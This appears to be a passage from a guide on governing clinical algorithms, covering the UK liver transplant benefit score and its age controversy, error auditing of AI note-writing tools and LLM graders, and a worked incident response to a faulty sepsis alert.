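Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The score combines two statistical models, one that estimates survival on the waiting list and one that estimates survival after the operation. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and doctors at that patient's centre decide whether to accept it. Before launch, Allen and colleagues tested the models on patient records they had not used to build them, and simulated who would have received a liver under each model alone and under the combined score.

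The five-year limit strongly affects who comes first. For example, one hypothetical patient is 30 and would live another three years without a transplant and 30 years with one. A second is 65 and would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one.

| Years of survival counted | Gain for the patient aged 30 | Gain for the patient aged 65 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | The 65-year-old |
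| 10 | 7 | 9 | The 65-year-old |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 27 | 11 | The 30-year-old |

Because the score counts only the first five years after a transplant, it leaves out 25 of the younger patient's 30 years. A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the launch. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when NHS Blood and Transplant set up the scheme. It also argues that the limit leads to an underestimate of the benefit for younger people.

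There is still a good argument for offering this liver to the 65-year-old, because she will probably die within a year or so without it, whereas the 30-year-old can wait for another and both may survive. But new patients keep joining the list, and many of them will be older and closer to death than he is. He may have to wait until he is just as ill, losing years of work and ordinary life.

### Faults and repairs

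The first known fault was a software error. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases, and the same release included what the organisation later called an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared by name when the computer ranked the list for a new liver. Staff removed it on 19 September. Counting the named patients for each donor every day and comparing that count with the usual number could catch such a fault on the first day.

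A second problem lay in the score itself. People with liver cancer rarely received offers during the scheme's early years. According to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, an NHS Blood and Transplant paper for the Liver Advisory Group, the committee that monitors the scheme had raised concerns about this by 2020. The score still relied on models from 2014, although the group had agreed to update the estimates regularly.

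In 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant told the group that recalculating the estimates had produced unexpected results. Its statisticians traced part of the problem to the reference year, which was the earliest year in which patients joined the list. The group agreed to use the most recent period, 2013 to 2016, instead. The new estimates came into use on 4 October 2022, about two years after the group learned of the monitoring committee's concern.

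The new models for patients without cancer took into account whether a patient was already in hospital, because this factor was statistically significant. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee and a core group of advisers, NHS Blood and Transplant set the factor to zero so that it no longer affected scores. A factor can improve a prediction and still be a poor basis for ranking patients, which is one reason to have clinicians review a model after statisticians update it.

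### The argument in *The Lancet*

In March 2023, Attia and colleagues, including surgeons and doctors in Edinburgh, published a letter in *The Lancet* about implausible results for patients with cancer. The model could predict that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than a similar patient without cancer. As with the pneumonia models' mistake about asthma, a likely explanation is that treatment hid the risk. Doctors had often given cancer patients a transplant before the tumour could kill them, so the records contained few deaths from untreated cancer.

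In July the journal printed a reply to the critics' letter, along with their response to that reply. The seven patient organisations cite the critics' two letters when describing how monitoring uncovered an unintended effect on cancer patients and led to an adjustment. Defenders of the scheme can fairly say that monitoring is meant to catch such effects. The critics complained mainly about transparency, as the title of their first letter reflects. Outsiders had to reconstruct how the score behaved. In 2025 the patient organisations were still asking for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it to the public. They also asked whether the adjustment for cancer patients had worked.

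The same critics then examined age in a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They used the records of about 1,800 patients whom the Edinburgh unit had assessed for a transplant, and filled in the score's other inputs with synthetic data. Younger and older patients had similarly severe liver disease by the usual blood-test scores.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
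|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival after a transplant is close to the five-year maximum (about 1,826 days) for both groups, so the score gives young patients little credit for the decades they could live beyond it. Nearly all the difference comes from the prediction that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant. The study found that some older patients could outrank much sicker young ones even when their own disease was too mild to meet the UK's minimum standard for joining the list.

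These figures show how the score treats age, but they don't count young people who died because of it. Older patients may well die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, so some of the gap could be justified. It is hard to tell how much, because a patient's waiting-list record ends when they get a liver, and the patients who got one quickly were often the sickest. The researchers acknowledged that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up could make the predictions less accurate.

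### Who watches the score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, an entry in the UK government's public register of algorithms, sets out the review timetable. Reviews take place every three months after a scheme starts, with a full review at five years. The relevant advisory group receives monitoring reports every six months. The director of organ donation and transplantation is the senior owner.

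As described, these arrangements are more thorough than those at many hospitals, but they have three weaknesses. The statistics team that develops the rules also shares responsibility for monitoring them, although Joyce and colleagues advise separating the two jobs. The entry lists a risk of "significant adverse effects for some patients" and relies on involving patients and clinicians to prevent them, but it sets no threshold at which anyone must act. NHS Blood and Transplant published the entry in June 2025, but it still gives the liver model's version as March 2018. It does not mention that the estimates changed in 2022 or that staff switched off a factor in 2023.

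The Liver Advisory Group acts as the governance committee, although formally it only advises. Its duties under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* include monitoring whether patients throughout the UK have equal access to transplants. The terms give one vote to each transplant unit and one to a representative for children, but none to patients. This seems a serious gap because the main dispute is about how to weigh one patient's claim against another's. A late-2025 issue of the transplant service's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that patient partners have since joined every organ advisory group and that meetings need them for a quorum.

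The group also receives reports on the quality of the score's inputs, which few hospital committees seem to get for their own algorithms. Centres must regularly send updated information on every active patient on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) covers how well they do this and explains that the score should reflect the latest update. If a patient has deteriorated since the last update, the ranking is still based on their earlier, healthier condition. Patients at a centre that sends updates late could therefore be ranked below equally ill patients elsewhere, and no test of the model's accuracy would identify the cause. A hospital could similarly report, for each ward, the share of patients whose latest blood results were more than a day old when the sepsis alert scored them.

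### The 90-month report

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, published in October 2025, compares the scheme's first seven and a half years with the period before it. It covers who joined the list, what happened to them, which livers transplant centres accepted, who received them, and survival at 90 days and one year after the operation. The table shows what happened to adults within a year of joining the list for a planned transplant. Each year starts on 20 March. The table omits patients who left the list for other reasons.

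| Joined the list in | Received a transplant | Died or became too ill | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

In the scheme's first year, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant fell from 11% to 6%, and more patients got a liver. The gain has since shrunk. Across all patients, the share was 10.9% in the three years before the scheme and 8.6% after it began, a period that includes the worst of the pandemic. That difference is too large to be due to chance. If the old rate had continued, about 150 more people would have died or become too ill within a year of listing. A before-and-after comparison can't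 prove that the score was responsible, because other parts of liver care also changed.

The rise in the number of people still waiting after a year probably has a different cause, a fall in the number of transplants. Surgeons performed 1,017 liver transplants from deceased donors in the year before launch and have averaged about 880 a year since launch, while the number of people joining the list each year has hardly changed. No ranking system can make up for that shortfall, although it does determine which patients go without a transplant.

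Survival after transplant did not change significantly at 90 days or one year. This is mildly reassuring, because a scheme that sends livers to sicker or older patients might have lowered survival.

The median age of adults joining the list was 55 before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56. But the age mix of those who received livers from donors after brain death changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0007). The shift therefore happened between joining the list and receiving a liver, when the score operates. The p-value doesn't show which ages gained, and the comparison also covers the pandemic, when the scheme stopped for more than three months. The 2024 Edinburgh study describes livers moving from younger patients to older ones.

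The report's statisticians also tested whether each age group's chance of a transplant within a year changed over time. They found a change in every group except those aged 17 to 24. The youngest adults may still have been affected, and the statisticians advise caution about this result because, when they divided that group's one-year results by quarter and outcome, 56% of the counts were below five patients. As with the chemotherapy patients, a single quarter contains too few patients, and combining the quarters into two or three longer periods would give a better answer.

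Another difficulty is that the score doesn't control most liver transplants. Outside the pandemic pause, 2,389 livers went to named patients on the main list, about half of transplants from donors after brain death and just over a third of all transplants from deceased donors. Centres also turn down many offers on a patient's behalf. Sixty-nine patients had 11 or more livers offered to them, and one had 34. When a young patient's score is too low for an offer, the centre can sometimes use a liver from a donor after circulatory death instead. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the formal review, calls these livers a lifeline for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that often begins before the age of 40. If doctors are compensating for the score in this way, steady overall results could hide the harm it would do on its own. Results broken down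 by age and donor type would help to show whether this is happening.

### Did monitoring fail?

Monitoring caught the technical faults, and staff removed the September 2019 error in just over a week. The monitoring committee saw that cancer patients were getting few offers and pressed for a change well before the critics' letter appeared. But the change took far too long, because some cancer patients cannot wait two years. A tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer an option.

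The argument about age is partly about what the score should aim to do. If the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, a young patient who can survive another two years should wait, and the score is working as its designers intended. Someone who thinks a liver should go to the person with the most life ahead, or the one who has suffered longest, will object however accurate the predictions are. One patient told the charities about itching so constant that sleep was almost impossible. Symptoms like that can ruin a life without making death in the next five years much more likely. They therefore barely count towards the score, and further monitoring can't settle how much they should count.

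Besides the disagreement about values, there is a mismatch between what the score predicts and what the scheme aims to achieve, as there is when cost is used to represent illness. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's official web page on the scheme, gives two expected results: fewer deaths on the waiting list and an increase in "the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers". The score counts life-years only up to five, so for many young patients it leaves out most of the life-years gained. The 90-month report could not have exposed this mismatch, because it measures survival for no more than one year after a transplant. The scheme's earliest patients had their operations more than seven years before the report, so the data for a longer comparison by age are starting to exist.

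Defenders of the five-year limit could answer that predictions 20 years ahead are much less certain than predictions for five, and that removing the limit would create the opposite unfairness. In the invented example, the 30-year-old would outrank the 65-year-old by 27 years to 11, even though the 65-year-old would die first. Both points are reasonable, and they justify a debate about whether the limit should be five, ten or 15 years, with the effect on each age group published. The 2015 warning was a chance to hold that debate before launch, and to make the results for younger patients one of the scheme's main measures from the first report.

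### The formal review

The full review, due at five years, took until the scheme was nearly eight years old. NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to patients at two webinars on 23 September 2025, which PSC Support advertised to its members. The charity's response six days later gives a detailed account of the draft:

- the score should no longer use age as an unadjusted variable
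- a score based on need should include quality of life and other clinical factors, because the risk of death alone doesn't capture need
- patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and the scheme should offer a tool for calculating scores
- cancer and the less common reasons for a transplant should join the main system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses
- the scheme needs clearer objectives and software that allows quick changes

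These proposals reflect agreement with much of the critics' case on age and would move the scheme some way from benefit towards need. Some will be difficult to carry out. Nobody has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, as the draft states, and a measure based on patients' own reports could favour those who describe their symptoms most forcefully. PSC Support wants centres to keep control of livers from donors after circulatory death until the new scheme has proved fair.

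The charity was most troubled that changes to the scheme that advisers had already agreed had not been made after more than five years. During that time the computer was ranking patients for about 600 livers a year. The government register lists the risk of unequal access "because IT systems fail to reflect latest clinical requirements", so NHS Blood and Transplant had recognised this hazard. Similar delays can occur when a committee records a decision without a deadline, a budget and someone to write the software.

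Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead implementation. He gave no date for a new score, and none appears to have come into use in 2026. The same organisation did change its priorities for hearts that year, announcing on 2 December that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Under the old rules, children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over and had waited five times as long. The change followed pressure from doctors and families.

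## Monitoring systems that write text

Statisticians can compare the liver score's predictions with how long patients lived. A tool that drafts consultation notes is harder to check, because two doctors could write different notes of the same consultation and both be right. Record summarisers and chat assistants that answer staff's questions about a patient pose the same problem. Before anyone can calculate a PPV or sensitivity for these systems, somebody has to read the text against the recording or the patient's record and decide what counts as an error.

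A clinician's own note can't serve as the reference standard for evaluating generated text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since a good note is shorter than the conversation.

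Errors in fluent text are easy to miss. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial note-writing tools and found that two had recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone, with invented findings that looked like any others. When a patient's name was inaudible, one tool wrote "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, but a doctor would at least notice that error.

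Readers cannot detect an omission from the text alone. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note listed a new prescription and left out the exchange. A reader who had not heard the conversation could not tell whether the doctor had asked.

### Types of error and grades of harm

The report should count each type of error separately, because a single total can hide a rise in the most dangerous type. The examples below come from the audit, except the last, which is invented.

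| Type of error | Example | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | An aspirin allergy, although the patient's answer was inaudible | Recording or transcript |
| Omission | No mention of the diagnosis the doctor gave, gastroenteritis | A list of the key facts, made before reading the note |
| Altered fact | Half the paracetamol dose the doctor specified | Recording or transcript |
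| Wrong patient, person or date | A grandmother's cancer listed as the mother's | Recording and patient record |
| Unsafe advice | A chat assistant suggests penicillin to treat a patient who is allergic to it | Patient record and clinical guidelines |

The type of error does not determine the harm. An invented aspirin allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack, whereas turning "yesterday" into the wrong calendar date often changes nothing. The audit used three grades:

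- critical: could plausibly change treatment or affect safety
- supporting: makes the record worse without changing what happens next
- peripheral: has no plausible consequence

Two clinicians regraded 32 of the errors between them. They matched the original grade 25 times and were never more than one grade away, so a hospital could probably apply such a scale consistently. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google, also considers how likely the harm is. It separates dangerous omissions, such as a missing contraindication, from general incompleteness. A committee's short list of events that must never occur could also include another patient's information appearing in a note.

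### Error rates in recent studies

For their audit, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three tools, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recorded or scripted, and none involved a real patient's care. A language model searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The remaining 618 errors affected 177 notes, or 31% (95% confidence interval 27% to 36%). Excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure was 25%.

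The audit paper also summarises studies by Asgari, Palm, Taylor and Bergman, each with colleagues, that counted errors in other ways.

| Study | Sample | Who judged the notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues (2026) | 565 notes from three tools | Language models; two clinicians checked samples | Error in 31% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues (2025) | 12,999 sentences from AI notes | 50 doctors | 1.47% of note sentences invented; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
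| Palm and colleagues (2025) | AI and doctors' notes of the same visits | Raters answering one yes-or-no question | Invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes |
| Taylor and colleagues (2026) | 356 AI drafts in real practice | The doctors who used them | Accidental omission in 18% of notes |
| Bergman and colleagues (2026) | 385 consultations in five countries | An automatic reviewer, and clinicians without it | Errors in 24.4% of AI notes by the first method, 6.2% by the second |

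Companies that sell these systems were involved in the Asgari, Palm and Bergman studies. The results also differ less than they appear to. If 1.47% of sentences contain invented information and the errors occur independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one such error.

The measured error rate can depend more on the instructions given to reviewers than on the tool. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the proposed errors in 115 notes twice. When they told it to reject any error it could defensibly reject, 28% of the notes had at least one error left. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 97% did. A committee should keep its review instructions fixed between reports, and should not compare its error rate with another hospital's unless both used the same instructions.

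### How many notes to read

Suppose the example hospital also has a tool that drafts 20,000 notes a quarter. Clinicians check a random 300 against the recordings and find no critical errors. The true rate could still be about 1%, by the rule of three:

Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of notes reviewed

If a share r of all notes contain a critical error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if 1% of the 20,000 notes written each quarter contain a critical error, 200 notes have one, but about 1 in 20 samples of 300 notes will contain none.

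| Notes reviewed without a critical error | Highest plausible rate | Affected notes among 20,000 | Time at ten minutes a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 500 hours |

The rule holds only if reviewers catch every critical error. If they catch only half, 300 notes give as much assurance as 150 would with perfect reviewers, and the highest plausible error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. Even with perfect reviewers, finding one critical error in the 300 notes would raise the highest plausible rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

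A workable quarterly plan for this tool might be:

1. Draw 300 notes at random, about 23 a week, and keep their recordings until the review is over. Without the recording, nobody can find the omissions.
2. Have the reviewer list the key facts from the recording before opening the note.
3. Give 50 of the notes to a second reviewer as well, to measure how often the two agree.
4. Review another 100 notes from riskier situations, such as telephone consultations, visits with an interpreter and new prescriptions. Report them separately, because they would distort the overall rate.

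This comes to 450 readings, or 75 hours. A smaller hospital could read 100 notes a quarter and combine the results from three quarters, as long as the software did not change during that time.

### Ratings from users and edits to drafts

Asking users to rate each output costs far less, but users rarely do it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant inside the patient record at a Brussels university hospital. In a month-long pilot with 28 doctors, users rated 47 of 815 replies (5.8%). After the hospital opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations in five months but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of replies.

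The ratings can be misleading. One doctor in the pilot gave a reply a thumbs-up, then commented that it had misreported an eye operation. Griot and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians rate a reply only if it is obviously wrong or exceptionally helpful, and that hospitals may need to sample conversations systematically instead. Feedback can still reveal faults that could affect many patients, as when one user noted that the assistant had no access to pathology reports.

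Software can track edits to every note by comparing the draft with the version the clinician signed. But as with overrides, a low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that clinicians aren't checking them carefully. In an experiment that Fox and colleagues cite in their study of graders, doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Many edits reflect personal style, so the report should separate changes to drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses from changes to wording.

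Reviewers can interpret the edit rate better if they read both the draft and the signed version of each sampled note. Suppose 12 of 300 drafts contain a critical error and clinicians correct four of them before signing. The error rate is then 4% in the drafts and 2.7% in the signed notes. If clinicians edit fewer drafts the next quarter, that quarter's sample can help explain why. Fewer errors in the drafts would suggest that the tool has improved. If the drafts contain as many errors as before but more remain in the signed notes, that would suggest clinicians are checking less, a form of automation bias.

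### Automatic grading

A second language model can grade every note against the transcript. Such graders are much better at finding what a note gets wrong than what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested eight grader designs on pairs of notes that differed by one error. If ties count as half, the graders gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%.

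Telling the grader to look for missing information helped little. The grader did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, along with 6% of complete notes.

A grader can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with the clinicians on 95. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of advice about children's care in which graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. The report should therefore give the share of unsafe notes the grader caught, with the counts behind it.

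Clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two doctors' ratings of the same output commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings of notes based on a language model's scoring criteria agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians' rankings agreed with each other, at roughly a thousandth of the cost. But agreement was only moderate in both comparisons, and ranking notes from best to worst doesn't show how many are unsafe.

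| Evidence | Strength | Weakness | Use in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician review of a random sample | Finds every type of error, including omissions | Slow; reviewers disagree | The error rate |
| User ratings | Reveal problems nobody thought to test for | Very few people respond | Cases to investigate |
| Edits to drafts | Cover every note at little cost | Missed errors look like correct text | Trends in changes to drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses |
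| Automatic grading | Covers every note; good at spotting altered facts | Misses most omissions; can change without notice | Notes for a clinician to check |

### An assistant built into a record system

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of combining these methods. It covers Hyperscribe, an assistant in the record system that Canvas Medical supplies to medical practices. Hyperscribe listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Canvas evaluated it using scores on test cases, comments from clinicians, technical records of delays and failures, and costs. Each change to the software had to pass the test cases before release.

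The scoring worked as follows:

1. The team assembled 823 cases, 736 from real consultations and 87 synthetic.
2. Two clinicians independently studied each case, chose the best and worst of several outputs, and wrote weighted criteria for a good one.
3. A language model scored the best and worst outputs three times. The team accepted the criteria only if the best output's lowest score was above the worst output's highest.
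4. Each version of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, and the language model scored them against the criteria.

Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on this and produced 1,646 accepted sets of criteria. Testing each version then cost about $3,600 in computing.

The first four versions had median scores of 83% to 84%, even though the team changed the instructions to the model, the data format and how the software divided up complex consultations. The fifth version used newer language models and scored 95%, and the last two stayed at about that level. So most of the gain probably came from the model makers' improvements. The tests also showed Canvas that smaller models could do the simpler steps without lowering the score, and using them cut running costs by 20% to 30%.

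Clinicians left 107 comments between September and December 2025, which led to more specific changes. After one reported that Hyperscribe had listed a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, the team rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Another clinician could not stop a recording while it was paused, so the team redesigned the controls. The test cases could not have revealed that problem, because they began with a finished transcript. The team also let clinicians set the level of detail, because some found the notes too long or too short.

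Over the three months, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, while the share of positive ones rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works. The evidence is weak, because those percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and the early users who wrote them may have been unusually keen. Canvas funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The paper does not report how many critical errors reached patients' charts. It mentions one patient's data appearing in another's chart, but only as an example of a problem that had no clear cause and needed longer research. One such case would matter more to a governance committee than a rise in the median score.

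### Has the system changed, or the grader?

Suppose an automatic grader used to pass 90% of a hospital's notes and now passes 80%. The note-writing tool may have got worse, or the grader may have become stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that when a supplier updates the model behind a grader, the hospital has a new grader even if the product's name stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes checks a hospital could run after such an update, including whether the grader favours longer answers or changes its verdict when two answers swap places.

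The hospital can keep 200 old notes, with their transcripts and clinicians' verdicts, and have the grader score them again every month. The notes never change, so any lasting change in their scores must come from the grader. If the grader passed 180 of them at launch and passes 160 now, its stricter marking could explain the whole drop in the tool's scores. If it still passes the same 180, the cause is probably the tool or the kinds of consultation the tool is handling. As with any software update, the analyst should compare individual verdicts as well as totals.

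The old notes can't show whether the grader is accurate on new kinds of consultation, so clinicians also need to review a fresh random sample each month without seeing the grader's assessments.

| Grader's pass rate on live notes | Its verdicts on the stored notes | Clinicians' review of fresh notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | More errors | The tool has got worse, or its cases are harder |
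| Falls | Stricter | No more errors | The grader has changed |
| Steady | Unchanged | More errors | The notes have got worse in a way the grader misses |
| Steady | More lenient | More errors | A change in the grader is hiding a decline |

*Who Drifted* (2026) turns the comparison with human-labelled cases into a statistical test that people can check at any time. It used chatbot answers and text summaries, not clinical notes. The method assumes that the human verdicts remain valid, so clinicians should replace old cases when standards of care or note-keeping change. Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the grader.

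### When the grader affects care

A grader that only adds figures to a report does not change patients' care. But if the grader blocks a note, or sends it back for rewriting before the clinician sees it, the grader becomes part of the treatment pathway and its mistakes can harm patients.

Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 notes omit something important, about the share found in the audit. A grader that flags 37% of incomplete notes and 6% of complete ones would block about 1,100 incomplete notes and 1,000 complete ones. The other 1,900 incomplete notes would go through, and clinicians might trust them more because they had passed. Real results could be worse, since Fox and colleagues found that thresholds set on their test notes did not carry over to notes from commercial tools. The committee should therefore review random samples of both blocked and passed notes, and track how long the blocked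 ones are delayed.

A grader also affects care when its scores are used to choose which version of a tool goes live, as they were for Hyperscribe. A hypothetical grader might catch 80% of invented facts but only 10% of omissions.

| | Invented facts per 100 notes | Omissions per 100 notes | All errors | Errors the grader finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| New version | 4 | 20 | 24 | about 5 |

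The hospital would choose the new version because its score is better, although it makes more errors. Repeating this with every update would favour tools whose errors the grader can't detect. To prevent this, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent assessors compare the old and new versions on cases nobody used during development, without knowing which version wrote which note or how the grader scored it.

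Switching off a faulty grader can also be risky, because staff may rely on it to stop unsafe notes. The hospital should test its fallback before the grader goes live, for instance by checking that clinicians have the time and transcripts to review every note themselves.

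## Acting on a warning and reporting it outside the hospital

Staff come to rely on many clinical algorithms, so a hospital should know before a fault appears who can switch each one off and what will replace it. Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They also say that clear accountability for each tool is often lacking.

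### One warning from start to finish

At 9 p.m. on a Saturday, a nurse at the example hospital reports that the sepsis alert has put a patient in septic shock in its lowest risk band. Under the committee's limits, one such case requires an investigation. It might go like this:

1. Confirm the data. The analyst on call saves the logs, then compares 20 patients' laboratory results with the values the algorithm received. Lactate results are arriving in different units from those the algorithm expects, so it reads them as a ninth of their true level. The mismatch began at noon on Thursday, when the laboratory updated its reporting software.
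2. Judge the possible harm. The analyst reruns last month's stored inputs with the wrong units, and the alert's sensitivity falls from 70% to 35%. The hospital has admitted about 260 patients since Thursday noon, of whom about 13 will have sepsis. The alert has probably missed eight or nine of them instead of the usual four.
3. Tell the people who use it. Someone phones the nurse in charge of every ward to say that a patient without an alert may still have sepsis. Few people would read an email in time.
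4. Choose a response. The senior doctor on duty suspends the alert, and nurses start screening patients by hand.
5. Look back for affected patients. The analyst recalculates the scores of everyone who has been in the hospital since Thursday noon, about 800 people if the average stay is five days. Doctors see the newly flagged patients who are still there that night. Staff phone the others on Sunday morning.
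6. Record the reason for the decision, who made it and when.
7. Set a date for review. The committee meets on Tuesday, and closes the case only when the repair has passed its tests and staff have checked every affected patient.

The committee's rule required only an investigation after one case, but such rules set a minimum response. Once the analyst found that the algorithm was misreading every lactate result, waiting for a second patient would have been pointless.

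This fault would not have shown up in the PPV. If the wrong units halve both the true and false alerts, the alert flags 500 patients a quarter, 175 of them correctly, so the PPV is still 35%.

The owner should also call the supplier, because other hospitals may have the same problem. British radiology departments can look up which hospitals use the same AI tool in a registry run by the Royal College of Radiologists.

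### Six possible responses

The example hospital might divide up the authority to act as follows.

| Response | When it fits | Who may order it | At night or at the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The PPV is 31%, inside the control limits | Owner | Can wait |
| Restrict to some patients | The fault affects one ward or age group | Owner, who tells the committee's chair that day | Senior doctor on duty |
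| Recalibrate | Predicted risks are too high or too low everywhere | Committee, after tests | Never |
| Return to an earlier version | The errors began with an update | Owner and chair together | Senior doctor and the IT engineer on call |
| Suspend | Many outputs are wrong, or nobody can find the cause | Chair, or the owner if the chair is unavailable | Senior doctor and the IT engineer on call |
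| Retire | The alert no longer helps, or a better one has replaced it | Committee | Never |

The responses run from mildest to most severe, but a hospital doesn't have to try them in that order. For example, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a fall in sensitivity may justify closer monitoring, extra sampling or a temporary suspension while staff investigate.

Recalibration means adjusting the predicted risks or the alert threshold to fit local patients. It is risky when nobody knows the cause of the problem. If the example hospital lowered the threshold to make up for the misread lactate values, the number of alerts would return to normal, but the wards would receive far too many once someone corrected the units. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore advises finding the precise cause before changing a model. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats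 retraining as an option after that investigation, not as an automatic response to every shift in the data.

Returning to an earlier version helps only if the new version caused the problem. The old software would misread the lactate values just as badly. The hospital also needs to have kept the old version working, which may be outside its control if the vendor runs the software.

Retiring an algorithm also takes planning. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, written for public health agencies, recommends moving the data, recording the lessons and telling the people affected.

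Suspending an algorithm should be easier than restarting it. If a doctor suspends the alert needlessly on a Saturday night, the hospital loses the alert's benefit for a day or two, and the doctor should not face criticism for a reasonable mistake. Restarting a faulty alert could harm patients for weeks, so the committee should make that decision. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every pre-launch test after any change to a model. After correcting a unit conversion, the hospital could rerun stored inputs and then let the alert run silently for a few days.

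The committee can do more than approve or reject a repaired version. Under AEGIS, a framework from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, the options for a new version are approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, an article on the Greek news site Newsbeast. A condition for the example alert might be a daily check of lactate values for the first month.

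The committee also has to meet often enough to make these decisions in time, as the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises.

### The suspension decision

The senior doctor suspended the alert without a calculation, because nobody knew that night what else might be wrong. By Sunday the committee's chair can compare the options properly. The next table counts serious harms per quarter and treats each one as equal to a case of sepsis. It rests on these invented assumptions:

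- Early treatment prevents sepsis in 40% of the patients who would otherwise develop it, as in the earlier examples.
- One false alarm in 100 leads to serious harm from needless treatment.
- In 20% of missed cases, staff would have started treatment early if they had not taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.
- Nurses who screen by hand find 200 of the 500 patients with sepsis and raise 500 false alarms.

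| | Working alert | Faulty alert | No alert, no fallback | No alert, nurses screen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis found | 350 | 175 | 0 | 200 |
| Cases prevented | 140 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Harm from needless treatment | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Harm from false reassurance | 12 | 26 | 0 | 24 |
| Net cases prevented | 121 | 41 | 0 | 51 |

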